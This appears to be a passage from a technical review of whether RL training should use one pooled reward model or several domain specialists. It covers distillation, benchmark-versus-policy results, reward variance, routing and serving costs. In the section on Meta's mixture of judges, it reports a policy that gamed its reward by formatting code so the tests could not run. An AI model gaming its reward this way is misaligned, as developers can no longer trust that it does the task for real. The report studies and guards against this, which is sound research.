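An older experiment found interference even between kinds of chat. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, trained reward models with 1.8 billion parameters on every combination of roleplay, chitchat and text-creation data, nearly all of it in Chinese. The specialists scored 56.7%, 54.3% and 58.1% on their own tasks, while the model trained on all three scored 52.0%, 51.5% and 54.8%. All these scores are close to chance, so the differences are weak evidence. If Quan held out a tenth of the 4,150 roleplay examples for testing, the standard error of one roleplay score would be about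 2.5 points, roughly half the 4.7-point gap between the two models on that task.

The pooled model clearly outperformed the specialists on images and video. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 236,000 examples from four tasks. They also trained single-task models, repeating each one's data until it had made as many updates as the pooled model.

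| What the reward model judges | Specialist, same number of updates | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Answers about videos | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Generated images | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated videos | 63.1 | 79.3 |

Longer training can't explain these gains, but the pooled model was trained on more distinct examples, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data. Giving the tasks unequal amounts of data did some harm. When generated video stayed at 10,000 examples and each other task grew from 10,000 to 30,000, accuracy on generated video fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, a small loss compared with the 16-point gain from pooling.

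The four visual tasks have more in common than maths and safety do. Judging whether an image matches a caption and judging whether an answer describes an image both require recognising what the image contains. Conflicting labels are probably rare, and every specialist can learn from the other tasks' data.

Text reward models can benefit in the same way. Malik and colleagues got their best averages by combining the Tulu and Skywork data. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that its code-only reward model scored 79.9% on RM-Bench maths, compared with 75.0% for a general Skywork model.

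### Distilling the specialists into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The on-policy version does this on text that the student generates, so the training corrects mistakes that the student makes. Nvidia combined specialist language models this way for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and *Open-MOPD* (2026) does the same with specialists in maths, code and instruction following.

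RM-OPD applies the method to reward models:

1. Train one specialist per domain from the same base model, then freeze its weights.
2. Start the student from the original base. For each of 128 prompts, spread evenly across the domains, the student writes eight judgements.
3. Use each prompt's domain label to send the judgements to the matching specialist. The specialist writes nothing. It reads each judgement and returns the probability it would have given to every token.
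4. Compare those probabilities with the student's to get a signal for every token.
5. Multiply the signals by a weight for the domain, then update the student with PPO's clipped step.
6. Repeat with fresh judgements for up to 1,000 steps.

If $p$ is the student's probability for a token and $q$ the specialist's, the signal in step 4 is

$$a = \log q - \log p$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gave it 0.5. The signal is $\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.92$, so training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the specialist 0.1, the signal is $\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.39$, and training makes the token less likely. This stage does not use the preference label. A judgement with 4,000 tokens produces 4,000 signals, whereas the original reward gave one result for the whole judgement.

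Su and colleagues also gave the specialists written criteria that are never included in the student's prompt. The maths criteria, for example, require solving the problem before comparing the answers, and the safety criteria treat refusing a harmless request as a failure. The student learns to imitate the judgements the specialists make using these criteria.

### Correcting for unequal token shares

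Equal numbers of prompts don't give the domains equal influence, because maths judgements are much longer. In the distillation runs, maths produced 63.3% of the generated tokens, code 22.0% and safety 14.8%. If $\beta_d$ is domain $d$'s share of the tokens and $\bar\ell_d$ its average loss per token, an ordinary average over all tokens gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_d \beta_d\, \bar\ell_d$$

Su and colleagues multiply each domain's token losses by $\alpha_d/\beta_d$ to give it a chosen share $\alpha_d$ instead. With a target of one third each, the multipliers are 0.53 for maths, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. In practice, they recalculate $\beta_d$ for each small batch.

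Without this correction, average accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, but hardly changed on maths. Most of the code drop comes from JudgeBench, where the difference is only seven out of 73 questions. On Themis's benchmark of 8,866 code pairs, accuracy was 0.15 points higher without the correction. The evidence is stronger for safety, where accuracy dropped by 6.2 points on 450 RewardBench 2 items, or nearly three standard errors.

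Unequal token shares probably don't explain why the original pooled model did badly at maths. If its judgements had similar lengths, maths had the most influence on its training, yet the model fell furthest behind the specialists in maths.

Domains can differ in how fast the student learns them, as well as in length. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) points this out and describes how Open-MOPD gives more weight to domains where the student and teacher differ most.

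### How much of the gap distillation closes

Across all 16 test sets, the distilled Qwen model recovers two thirds of the gap between the pooled model and the specialists. The distilled DeepSeek model does better than the specialists, averaging 76.1% against 75.1%. On the narrower set of 12 tests that Su and colleagues used for their analysis, the DeepSeek results by domain are:

| Reward model | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
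|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Three specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| Distilled | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The distilled model's lead over the specialists seems to depend on the written criteria. Without them, its average fell 1.7 points to 77.8%, about halfway between the pooled model and the specialists. The specialists were scored on their own tests without the criteria. Adding the criteria to their prompts might have raised their scores too, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation itself produces a better judge than the specialists.

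The method worked less well on several tests. On RewardBench 2 maths with the Qwen base, the distilled model scored 54.1%, compared with the specialist's 62.8%. It trailed the safety specialist by 9 points on a 1,677-item test in which the reward model has to rank the best answer above every alternative. On RM-Bench code it scored 53.4%, no better than the pooled model's 53.7%.

None of the specialists trained on chat. On RM-Bench's chat comparisons between answers of similar style, the distilled DeepSeek model scored 61.0%, the pooled model 58.1% and the untrained base 59.4%. With only 129 prompts, these differences are too small to interpret. A developer who needs a chat judge would have to train a fourth specialist or find another teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that Nvidia used an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

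### The cost of the extra training

Training three specialists and distilling them into a student takes four training runs, while the pooled design takes one. With 128 prompts per step and eight judgements per prompt, 1,000 steps of distillation produce just over a million judgements. If these average 4,000 tokens, the student generates about 4 billion tokens, all of which the specialists must process. Su and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H800 GPUs for distillation.

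The specialists also need to be available throughout the run. Three 7-billion-parameter models fit easily on that hardware, but larger sets don't. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialist language models with 250 billion parameters each, which don't all fit on the accelerators at once. The developers kept copies of all twelve in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time, grouping the student's answers by specialist to reduce the number of swaps.

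In Su and colleagues' version, the student and specialists must share a tokenizer, and the developer needs access to the specialists' token probabilities. That rules out commercial judges that return only text or a final score. The student also copies a specialist's confident errors. When a prompt belongs to two domains, only one specialist corrects the student.

After training, the developer can discard the specialists and the router and run one model. However, the written criteria make that model slower because they raised the average length of its judgements by 26%, from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

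## Whether accuracy differences survive reinforcement learning

In the experiments on matched data, specialists scored 2 to 11 points higher than the pooled model in average accuracy. Developers want a better policy, though, and a reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can produce a policy that is no better, or even worse.

### Why a few points may not matter

Suppose a policy generates one good and one bad answer to each prompt, and each update pushes it towards the answer that the reward model scores higher. If the reward model's accuracy is $p$, a share $p$ of the updates push towards the good answer and $1-p$ push towards the bad one. The net push towards good answers is proportional to $2p-1$, which is 0.40 at 70% accuracy and 0.44 at 72%. The weaker reward model therefore needs about 10% more updates to move the policy equally far, and the two policies end up much the same.

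This assumes the mistakes are scattered at random. If most of them share a cause, such as a preference for long wrong programs over short right ones, the policy can learn to write long wrong programs, and further training makes the problem worse. Benchmark accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't show how easily a policy could exploit them.

Benchmarks use answers from models other than the one being trained. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which may resemble each other more closely or contain different errors.

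### Best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used 113 reward models to choose among them, on seven tests covering maths, code, general knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. Scores in the benchmark's maths domain predicted results on maths and coding tests especially well.

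That correlation comes from favourable conditions. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The researchers also chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that it mattered less which answer was chosen.

For PPO, they trained the same starting policy separately with each of 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu preference data. They scored each resulting policy on nine tests, where the starting policy averaged 54.1. The table shows eight of the 17 reward models, all trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data.

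| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, another run | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork, another run | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
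| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the 17 reward models were Tulu-family models trained on correctly labeled Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Across the nine, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A very bad reward model does score poorly both on the benchmark and after PPO, so the benchmark is still useful for ruling models out.

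Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data raised the benchmark score by about 8 points, but the PPO result was only 0.5 points above the average of the two Tulu-only runs, which differed by 0.8 points. Pooling the two sources therefore had no measurable effect on the average policy score.

A single domain could still show an effect that the average obscures. If a better code reward raised one coding test by 3 points, the nine-test average would rise by a third of a point, well within the noise. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which obscures any damage a reward model does later in training. A developer comparing a pooled model with specialists should look at each domain's results over the whole run.

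### Reward models from another lineage

Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage between the reward model and the policy, and the gap remained when they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The mismatch wasn't large, because the policy, Tulu 3, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

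This weakens the argument that specialists let a developer choose the best base model for each domain. Specialists built on different bases can't all share the policy's lineage, so some would be at a disadvantage if lineage matters as much as it did here. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, so it is unknown whether a Qwen-based maths specialist's benchmark lead would carry over to reinforcement learning.

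### What the Skywork result means for narrow data

The reward model trained only on Skywork data beat both Tulu-only models on the benchmark but produced a worse policy. A second Skywork-only model, trained for two passes, produced an even worse policy, which scored 57.0. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference between Skywork's prompts and the Tulu prompts they used in PPO.

If they are right, the risk for a specialist comes from prompts unlike those it was trained on. For a code specialist, these could come from the router or from a new kind of coding task that the developer adds to the policy's training. A pooled model is more likely to have been trained on something similar.

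The prompts may not be the whole explanation, because the Skywork-only model also did worse than the Tulu-only models at best-of-16, where the prompts came from the seven tests rather than the Tulu data. Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning both involved answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the Tulu data includes answers by that model. The Skywork-only model may have done worse because its training data had less writing like this policy's, though it also had less than a third as much training data overall. So a specialist's preference pairs should include answers from the policy it will train, as well as prompts from the right domain.

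### Two equally accurate models that teach at different speeds

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

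Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently from the policy $\pi$. The variance is high when the reward model gives widely different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

Take the prompt about preparing for a job interview again, with three possible answers and invented scores from two reward models:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
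| Specific advice | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generic advice | 49% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Off topic | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both models rank all three answers correctly and use the range from 0 to 1. The policy's average reward is 0.60 under model A and 0.94 under model B, so the specific answer has an advantage of 0.40 under A and only 0.06 under B. Model A pushes the policy towards specific advice almost seven times as strongly. The reward variance is also lower under B (0.011, compared with 0.162 under A) because most of B's range separates the other two answers from one that the policy hardly ever gives.

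Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound rises as the average reward variance falls, in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles it, whatever the reward model's accuracy. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, though this proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer.

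The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true preferences. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on the same overall scale.

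| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

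The squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models and could start to fall. Accuracy therefore still matters in long runs.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation depends partly on the deliberately squeezed model and shouldn't be taken as a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

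The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. The reward model with the highest variance was too inaccurate to be the best for any policy. However, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the top-ranked response.

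Low variance in one domain is easy to miss in a pooled model. Its scores may be well spread overall but close together for competing programs, in which case the policy learns slowly from coding prompts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would restore the training signal in the example above whenever a group contained only specific and generic answers, but it would also magnify differences that are just noise. A developer can check for the problem before training, with little compute, by sampling several answers to each prompt from the policy and comparing the spread of scores by domain. None of the comparisons between pooled models and specialists includes this figure.

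### The policies trained on HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues used RLOO to train policies from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with two of their HelpSteer3 reward models and Nvidia's earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. MT Bench, Arena Hard and WildBench all use a language model to judge the policies' answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | WildBench coding |
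|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9 | 73.7 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Earlier Nvidia model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score but produced the worst of the three trained policies. Nvidia's earlier model scored almost 12 points lower on RM-Bench, yet its policy did better on every test in the table. The model with the best JudgeBench score did produce the best policy, but the JudgeBench scores put the other two in the wrong order.

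The policies differed in their training prompts as well as their reward models, because each trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The multilingual run used prompts in Chinese, Korean, French and other languages, while the tests are mostly in English. A fair comparison would train all three policies on the same prompts. The general, STEM and code reward model favors long answers, which may also have helped its policy if the language models judging the tests favor them too.

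The HelpSteer3 code specialist did badly on tests of program correctness, but the policy trained with the general, STEM and code model gained 10.3 points on WildBench coding. The policy trained with Nvidia's earlier model, whose preference data left out coding prompts, gained 5.9. The two runs also differed in the reward model's base and in their prompts, so the code pairs may not explain the whole difference. They may still have helped, because WildBench scores the whole answer to a realistic request, which comes closer than a correctness test does to what the HelpSteer3 annotators rewarded. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy with the code specialist itself.

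### Separate reward models and judges at Meta

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) come closest to directly testing one reward model against several. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, maths and code, user engagement, and safety. Each prompt's task determines its reward model, without a score threshold like the one in Llama 2's rule.

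Xu and colleagues use three reward models for the five tasks. One covers safety, one predicts engagement, and a helpfulness model covers chat, instruction following, maths and code, so coding prompts never had a code specialist. They expected the pooled helpfulness model to beat separate ones because its tasks are positively correlated, but they report no test of this.

The system also uses a "mixture of judges". Some are verifiers, such as unit tests for code, and others are language models that check for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals. An answer that fails any judge for its task counts as a violation. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass every judge and have a high reward, and less likely to produce violations.

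For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a single reward model on the combined training data of all three reward models and used that model for PPO on all prompts. Both policies started from the same checkpoint and trained for 600 steps. The figures below are percentages, and the last column is for the version of Meta's method that did best on maths and code.

| Test | Starting policy | One reward model, PPO | Three reward models and judges |
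|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP code, no examples in the prompt | 51 | 0.2 | 63 |
| MBPP code, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| HumanEval code, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
| HumanEval code, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrongful refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 12 | 4 |

With a single reward model, the policy's scores on coding problems fell almost to zero when the prompt included no examples. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. The policy still solved most of the problems when the prompt included four examples, so it had probably learned to present its answers in a form the tests couldn't run, rather than forgotten how to program.

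An ablation suggests that the pooled reward model did not cause the collapse in coding scores under PPO. Xu and colleagues removed all the judges and kept everything else, including the three separate reward models. After about 180 steps, the policy's scores on coding problems without examples dropped much as they had under PPO. Scores on MATH and GSM8K still rose, though by less than with the judges. So the judges, rather than the split into three reward models, prevented the collapse.

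The experiment can't isolate what the division contributed on the other tests, because the main comparison changes the reward models, the judges and the training algorithm together, and the ablation removes only the judges. The safety results are mixed, with fewer wrongful refusals but slightly more unsafe answers, although safety is where a separate reward model might have been expected to help most. The practical lesson for code is that a developer whose policy is gaming the reward should add unit tests before training a specialist.

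### Policies trained with routed reward models

Several experiments have tested routing during training, but with existing reward models instead of purpose-built specialists. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used a router to choose among four language models of about 7 billion parameters each, with the models' output probabilities serving as rewards. The chosen model ranked answers from the policy, Llama 3 8B, which then learned from the resulting preference pairs through direct preference optimization.

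The router in *LASeR* is a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and observing the results. For each batch of prompts, it estimates how well each reward model will work, adds a bonus for models it has rarely tried on similar prompts, and picks the model with the highest total. It measures success by the policy's training loss, so it favours reward models whose preferences the policy learns easily. This needs no correct labels, but the router may also favour a reward model with a simple bias, such as always preferring the longer answer, because that is easy to learn too.

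| Source of the preferences | Average accuracy on StrategyQA, GSM8K and MMLU |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 71.8 |
| Average of all four reward models' scores | 73.7 |
| Trained classifier as router | 74.6 |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.7 |
| Single model with the best RewardBench score | 74.9 |
| *LASeR* | 76.3 |

The bandit gained 1.5 points over the best single reward model. On open-ended requests, its policy won 56.3% of comparisons against the policy trained with that model. The classifier did no better than choosing at random. It is the closest of these methods to an ordinary domain router, since it learned in advance which reward model suits which prompt.

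*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* reports a replication with less favourable results for *LASeR*. Wu and Lu used four stronger reward models and compared several ways of choosing between them, including their own BayesianRouter. This router first learns from about 50,000 labelled pairs which reward model tends to be right on which kind of pair. During training, it keeps a range of plausible values for each model's usefulness, draws one at random from each range, and picks the model with the highest draw, so models whose usefulness is uncertain still get tried. The first three columns below show win rates against the starting policy, and the last two show accuracies.

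| Source of the preferences | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each test | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| *LASeR* | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter beats the best single model on all five tests, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, while *LASeR* scores below that model on all five. Wu and Lu found that *LASeR* often settled on one reward model after a few batches. BayesianRouter's gains are small for the size of the tests. Its lead is two questions out of 80 on MT-Bench and 15 problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K, the latter about one standard error by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Leading on all five tests is some evidence that BayesianRouter is better, but with only one training run per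 method, much of the difference could be due to chance.

The router's accuracy may explain why the gains are small. Wu and Lu tested the router's pretrained part on pairs where at least one of the four reward models was right. On new pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset also used in its training, the model it chose was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, which was new to it, almost all of that advantage disappeared (87.9% compared with 87.7%). A fixed rule that sent each RewardBench 2 domain to its best reward model would have beaten the learned router in four of the five domains, but only someone who had already seen the results could write that rule.

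Both studies leave the main question open because all the candidates were general models, and the router relied on accidental differences between them. Deliberately trained specialists should differ more, so good routing would help more and bad routing would do more harm. Both studies also used direct preference optimization, which needs only the order of two answers, so differences in scale between reward models never affected the policy. Wu and Lu leave PPO to future work.

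### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains the same policy once with a pooled reward model and once with specialists built from the same base model and preference pairs. Su et al. and Pan matched the two designs to varying degrees but compared only the reward models. Xu et al. trained policies but changed the judges and the algorithm along with the reward models. Any claim that either design produces better policies is therefore an inference from reward-model accuracy, and the PPO results above show how unreliable that inference can be.

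A well-funded lab could run the experiment. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. Testing two designs with three seeds each would take about 4,600 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what their whole project used. Both designs would need the same starting policy, prompts and number of steps. Their scores would also need to be rescaled within each domain so that a difference in spread isn't mistaken for a difference in quality. Running the experiment with and without verifiers on maths and code would also show whether the choice of reward model still matters once programs check the answers.

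## What several reward models cost to serve and maintain

No experiment has shown which design trains the better policy, so developers may well choose based on cost. Full-size specialists multiply the memory a developer needs, but not necessarily the computation, because each answer can still pass through just one reward model.

### Memory and computation for one training step

At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter reward model take 140 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Four specialists of that size need 560 GB. Four specialists with 8 billion parameters each need 64 GB, less than half the memory of the single 70B model.

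The computation depends on how many tokens the reward model reads. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For a scalar model with $N$ parameters that scores $A$ answers of $T$ tokens each, the total is

$$C \approx 2NTA$$

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes training steps with 8,192 answers, 16 to each of 512 prompts. If every answer had 2,000 tokens and went to a 70B scalar model, scoring one step would take

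$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 2{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 1.6 hours for this, and 64 of them would need about 90 seconds. (The formula leaves out the tokens in the prompt.)

| Reward models | Memory for weights | Operations if one model scores each answer | Operations if every model scores each answer |
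|---|---|---|---|
| One 70B | 140 GB | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Four 70B | 560 GB | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| One 8B | 16 GB | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Four 8B | 64 GB | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Routing each answer to one model leaves the computation unchanged, while scoring every answer with all K models multiplies it by K. Llama 2's rule falls in between because only answers to untagged prompts needed both scores. A second model adds little computation if it's small. Adding an 8B safety model to a 70B helpfulness model, the sizes Meta used in its later system, raises the computation by 11% even if both models score every answer.

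The relative increase in compute from using several reward models depends on the rest of the training step. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about six. If the policy and the reward models are the same size and process the same text, one scalar score adds a quarter to the step's operations, and four scores double them. The increase is smaller when the policy reasons at length and the reward models receive only the final answer, as the judge does in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. With 18,000 tokens of reasoning before a 2,000-token answer, scoring with four models would add only a tenth.

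Compression can reduce the memory needed. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on its 120-billion-parameter language model, describes storing the model's weights at an average of about 4.75 bits per parameter while keeping 99.8% of its median benchmark accuracy. At that precision, four 70B specialists would need about 166 GB, not much more than one uncompressed 70B model. But those benchmarks tested a policy, and reward models often have to separate two answers with very similar scores, so a developer should check that compression doesn't change the rankings.

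### Uneven batches and idle servers

Suppose four specialists each run on their own equally fast server, and 60% of the 8,192 answers are maths. The maths server scores 4,915 answers. If the rest are divided evenly, each of the other servers scores about 1,092 and is idle for 78% of the time the maths server needs. Four copies of a pooled model could score 2,048 answers each and finish in 42% of that time.

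If the largest domain has a share $s_{\max}$ of the scoring work, $K$ equal specialist servers take $K s_{\max}$ times as long as $K$ copies of a pooled model. Here that is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

Giving the maths specialist 60% of the GPUs works while the mix of domains stays the same, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes keeping a fixed ratio of domains in every batch. But the mix can change completely between training stages. The reasoning teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* trained on batches with 90% science, 5% maths and 5% competitive coding. GPUs also can't always be divided in proportion to the work, because a 70B specialist needs at least two 80 GB GPUs even if it scores only one answer in twenty.

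An overloaded reward server doesn't always slow down training. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, generation overlaps with the policy update, so the slower of the two determines how long each step takes. That is usually generation, because a few answers run much longer than the rest. Scalar reward models could score the finished answers while the long ones are still running, so idle specialists would waste hardware but add little training time.

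More models also make a training job harder to start and keep running. Nvidia's jobs already combine training workers, generation workers, task environments and judges, each with different hardware needs. On about 1,000 GPUs, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s job took 38.8 minutes to initialise from scratch, mostly because each worker and judge server compiled the same code separately. Saving the compiled code reduced this to 0.4 minutes. Specialists with the same architecture could probably share that saved code, but those built on different base models would need separate versions.

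*Nemotron 3 Super* also reports that, at this scale, so many processes needed network ports that they often tried to use the same one, and jobs failed. Extra reward servers would make these conflicts more likely. The reports don't measure how often judges themselves fail. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes 56% of software failures to generation engines and 36% to sandboxes and tool calls, but doesn't list judges separately.

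### Sharing servers and using adapters

The developer can keep the specialists in ordinary memory and load them onto the GPUs one at a time, as the Solar Open 2 team did with its specialist language models. A 70B model split across eight GPUs takes up 17.5 GB on each and loads in 0.7 seconds, assuming a transfer rate of 25 GB a second per GPU. Four loads per training step add almost no time, but a load for every answer would take longer than the scoring. The system therefore has to group answers by domain before scoring them, which means waiting for more of them to finish.

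Training libraries such as OpenRLHF and veRL let the developer give a reward model its own GPUs or place it on GPUs that the policy uses. Nvidia's NeMo RL works with a companion library, NeMo Gym, which puts agents, models and reward calculations behind separate servers. The training program requests a reward in the same way whether a test suite or a language model produces it, so the routing code can be simple.

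Adapters save the most memory. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ (8,192 by 16) and $A$ (16 by 8,192) together contain 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many. In a model with the layer sizes of Llama 3 70B, rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices add about 207 million parameters, or 0.4 GB. Four specialists would then need less than 142 GB instead of 560 GB.

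Adapters also solve the load problem, because every server can hold all four adapters. The inference engine vLLM, which Nvidia uses for generation, can apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch. Each scalar specialist needs its own final scoring layer, so the developer has to make sure the engine switches that layer too. An adapter can't change the base model as freely as full training can, and the developer has to test its accuracy separately.

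A reward model can also take its criterion as part of the input. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a scalar reward model that reads a written principle along with the answer and predicts whether the answer satisfies it. The reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Computing it takes about as much work as generating one token, and a developer can switch from a principle about readable code to one about unnecessary refusals without loading another model. The principle works much like the system prompts that helped the pooled models in InternLM2 and Themis.

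### What generative judges change

Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative reward model takes more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as a scalar model of similar size. They base this on the number of tokens generated. A scalar model needs the equivalent of one token per judgement, while a generative model may produce hundreds.

That count leaves out the tokens the models read. A judge that reads two 2,000-token answers and writes 1,000 tokens processes 5,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for a scalar model scoring one answer, so it performs about 2.5 times as many operations. The difference in GPU time is larger, because the judge has to write its tokens one at a time, and each requires another pass through the weights. The actual ratio depends on how long the judgements are and how many the server can process together.

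Wang and colleagues also had the judge produce 32 judgements per item and averaged its scores. This raised their best results from 84.2% to 85.5% on RM-Bench and from 75.1% to 78.6% on JudgeBench, but took 32 times the compute. In early 2025 they considered generative reward models much less practical than scalar ones for reinforcement learning. By the end of the year, Nvidia was training Nemotron 3 Nano with a generative reward model. Nvidia said such models generalise better and lower the risk of reward hacking.

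With judges of this kind, memory becomes the larger obstacle to running several specialists. The Nemotron 3 Nano judge has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for each token. It needs less than a third of the operations per token of an ordinary 70B model, but its weights take up 470 GB at two bytes per parameter. Four specialists of that size would need 1,880 GB. The judge built from Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, so even a single copy needs 1,100 GB.

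Shorter judgements reduce serving costs without changing the number of models. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia trained a version of the Ultra judge with a penalty on long reasoning and combined this judge with a method for generating several tokens at a time. Nvidia reports substantially faster training but gives no figure for the judge alone.

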